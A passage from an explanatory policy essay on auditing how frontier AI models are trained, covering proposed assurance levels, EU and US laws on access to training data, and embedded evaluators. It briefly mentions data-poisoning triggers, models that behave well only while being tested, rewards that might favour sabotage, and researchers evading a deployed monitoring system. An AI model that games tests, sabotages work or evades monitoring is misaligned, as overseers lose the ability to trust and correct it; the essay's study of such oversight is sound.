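Another aviation rule might make developers more willing to cooperate. US law bars the use of the Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection for forensic reports would address some of the legal worries that make developers secretive, and plaintiffs could still gather their own evidence.

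Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies check themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX under powers delegated by the regulator, and two crashes killed 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. Staff who investigate their own company's rewards and datasets could face the same pressure shortly before a launch.

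### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for combining these practices. The table sets out its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper calls its cost figures very uncertain, and its dates for the higher levels depended on investment beginning soon.

| Level | Length and cost | Evidence about training | Protection against deception | Ready |
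|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several checkpoints or variants, company statements about training | Little, because auditors mostly take the company's word | January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training logs, parts of the training data, computing records | Catches carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
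| AAL-3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, the training data, detailed logs | Catches most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Designed to catch deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

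The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An AAL-1 auditor could do some forensic work, such as plotting a behaviour over training. This needs only queries, but the checkpoints must come from during training and not just be release candidates. Tracing data becomes possible at AAL-2, but the auditor sees only parts of the data. A random tenth of the corpus should contain about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, which an auditor who knows the trigger can find, but a sample the company chooses may contain none.

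Auditors would receive full training data only at AAL-3, which is a long way from current practice. The paper found that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. It found the same for models' written reasoning, though METR has since read raw reasoning text from four companies. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI may be an exception for training data.

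The methods listed for the four levels also omit retraining a model without the suspected data or reward. An AAL-4 audit could therefore establish exactly what a developer did and still leave the cause of a behaviour in doubt.

Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had found that the publicly known outside audits of proprietary models relied on queries and limited documents such as model cards. They examined what each kind of access lets an auditor do. With gradients, for instance, an auditor can construct attacks from apparently meaningless text that a person would be very unlikely to try. With activations, an auditor who worries that a model flatters conservatives and liberals differently can test whether its internals represent the user's politics. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to learn how the developer chose its data, because neither gradients nor weights show this.

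The assurance levels also address whether the auditor can trust the material. Someone with a complete dataset and every checkpoint may have better technical evidence than an AAL-2 auditor but still be unable to tell whether the developer prepared it specially for the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that an audit should cover the whole company. It warns of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine a well-behaved public model while a riskier one runs internally. This objection applies to an audit of one model's training. However, a developer may use the same scoring programs and datasets for many models, so a cause found in one can lead the auditor to others that may share it.

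### What the law lets anyone obtain

Laws that mention training data mostly require a public description of it, while newer laws on frontier models focus on safety plans and incident reports.

Among the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure about training. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template for this summary, larger companies list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which most must give the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation covers the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and filtered it, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices.

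Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". These powers became enforceable in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The articles don't name datasets, checkpoints or activations. The wording seems broad enough to include them, but a provider could dispute whether they are necessary.

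Private auditors get no such right under the Act, but its accompanying code of practice requires signatories to use independent external evaluators if they can find qualified ones. Under the code, those evaluators should have appropriate access, but it does not define what that means in practice.

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It gives nobody a right to inspect the data. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't require an outside audit or the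 disclosure of checkpoints, but it protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee may be the only person able to tell an authority that a record is missing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. It shares much of its vocabulary with California's law, including a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations for a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

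The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would largely replace all three states' frontier laws with federal rules and create two kinds of audit. Large frontier developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development in three years would also need a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

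Both kinds of auditor would have access to records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work, but the access clauses don't mention training data, checkpoints or weights. An auditor checking compliance might have trouble getting these if the company's framework makes no promises about training. An organisation assessing whether the safeguards are adequate would have a stronger case for access, because it is hard to judge a safeguard against deception without knowing whether training rewarded deception.

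| Law | Training data | Checkpoints and internals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public summary; more detail for the Commission, possibly the data | Possibly available to the Commission |
| California AB 2013 | Public summary only | No |
| California SB 53 | No specific right | No specific right |
| New York RAISE Act | No specific right | No specific right |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Possibly available to auditors | Possibly available to auditors |

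The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provisions are also weak on preserving evidence. They would require a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but they set no such period for rollouts or checkpoints. The evidence needed to check the report could therefore be deleted while the report is still on file.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Another part of the same package would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build AI, and the office of his co-author Lori Trahan says the suspension would cover AB 2013. Congress could therefore give auditors better access while removing California's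 public summaries. A separate proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission set national requirements for publishing information about training data.

### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and its first four assessors have since agreed terms. Legislation could take years, so outsiders may first learn how a frontier model's training produced its behaviour through these voluntary arrangements.

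There is a dispute over what evaluators can then tell the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI used to let evaluators publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but work done before release fell under a confidentiality agreement and needed the company's approval. METR was still able to publish its full report on GPT-5. The new terms are more complicated and vary between evaluators.

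Developers can reasonably ask to review such reports, which could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. But control over publication matters more in a training audit than in a capability test. If a company plays down a bad test result, outsiders can repeat the test on the released model, but they can't repeat a search of private rollouts, so deleting a paragraph from the report may remove the only public evidence.

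An audit can protect a company's secrets without letting the company control the conclusions. For example, an auditor can read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the government's copy first. The report would also have to describe any important limits on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing a rule from financial auditing, where auditors draw an adverse conclusion if they can't get the evidence they need and there is no adequate justification.

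### Should deeper audits get the money?

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluations must be hard to game because AI agents choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour difficult to predict or contain. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, but it can't change the rewards used to train it. Deeper audits can also prevent a fault from recurring. Investigating the goblins earlier might have kept them out of GPT-5.5, and the benefit would be much greater if a reward had favoured sabotage.

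There are also strong reasons to use cheaper methods. Behavioural tests work on models of any design, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that their results show how the system would behave in practice. By comparison, attribution scores are estimates, and labels on internal features may be wrong. Deeper access also exposes more secrets, and AuditBench and Anthropic's sabotage test showed that it isn't always necessary. Monitoring a deployed model can stop harm even when nobody knows the cause, if the monitor detects the behaviour.

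Spending on deeper audits could also leave fewer developers with any outside scrutiny. If an AAL-3 audit costs $4 million a year, the same money would pay for 6 to 13 AAL-1 audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. It found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had used outside assessors inconsistently, and it identified no outside testing of Chinese models before release. For a developer with no outside testing, a few weeks of behavioural tests would almost certainly be more useful than a long study of its reward code.

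At a company that already has extensive tests and still has serious incidents, more tests may add less than finding out why its models misbehave. OpenAI had a monitoring system, and METR and Redwood found ways to evade it within three weeks.

Behavioural testing and forensic analysis compete for funding mainly when it comes to investigations, because keeping the records is cheap. Storing the thousand checkpoints priced earlier would cost about a tenth as much per year as the cheapest AAL-1 audit. A sensible budget would therefore pay for behavioural tests and record-keeping at every frontier developer, and for a forensic investigation when a test result or an incident calls for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends continuous monitoring of fast-changing behaviour and separate reviews after events such as training runs, releases and incidents. The developer would need to agree to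 such reviews in advance, since it may be least willing to open its records just after an incident.
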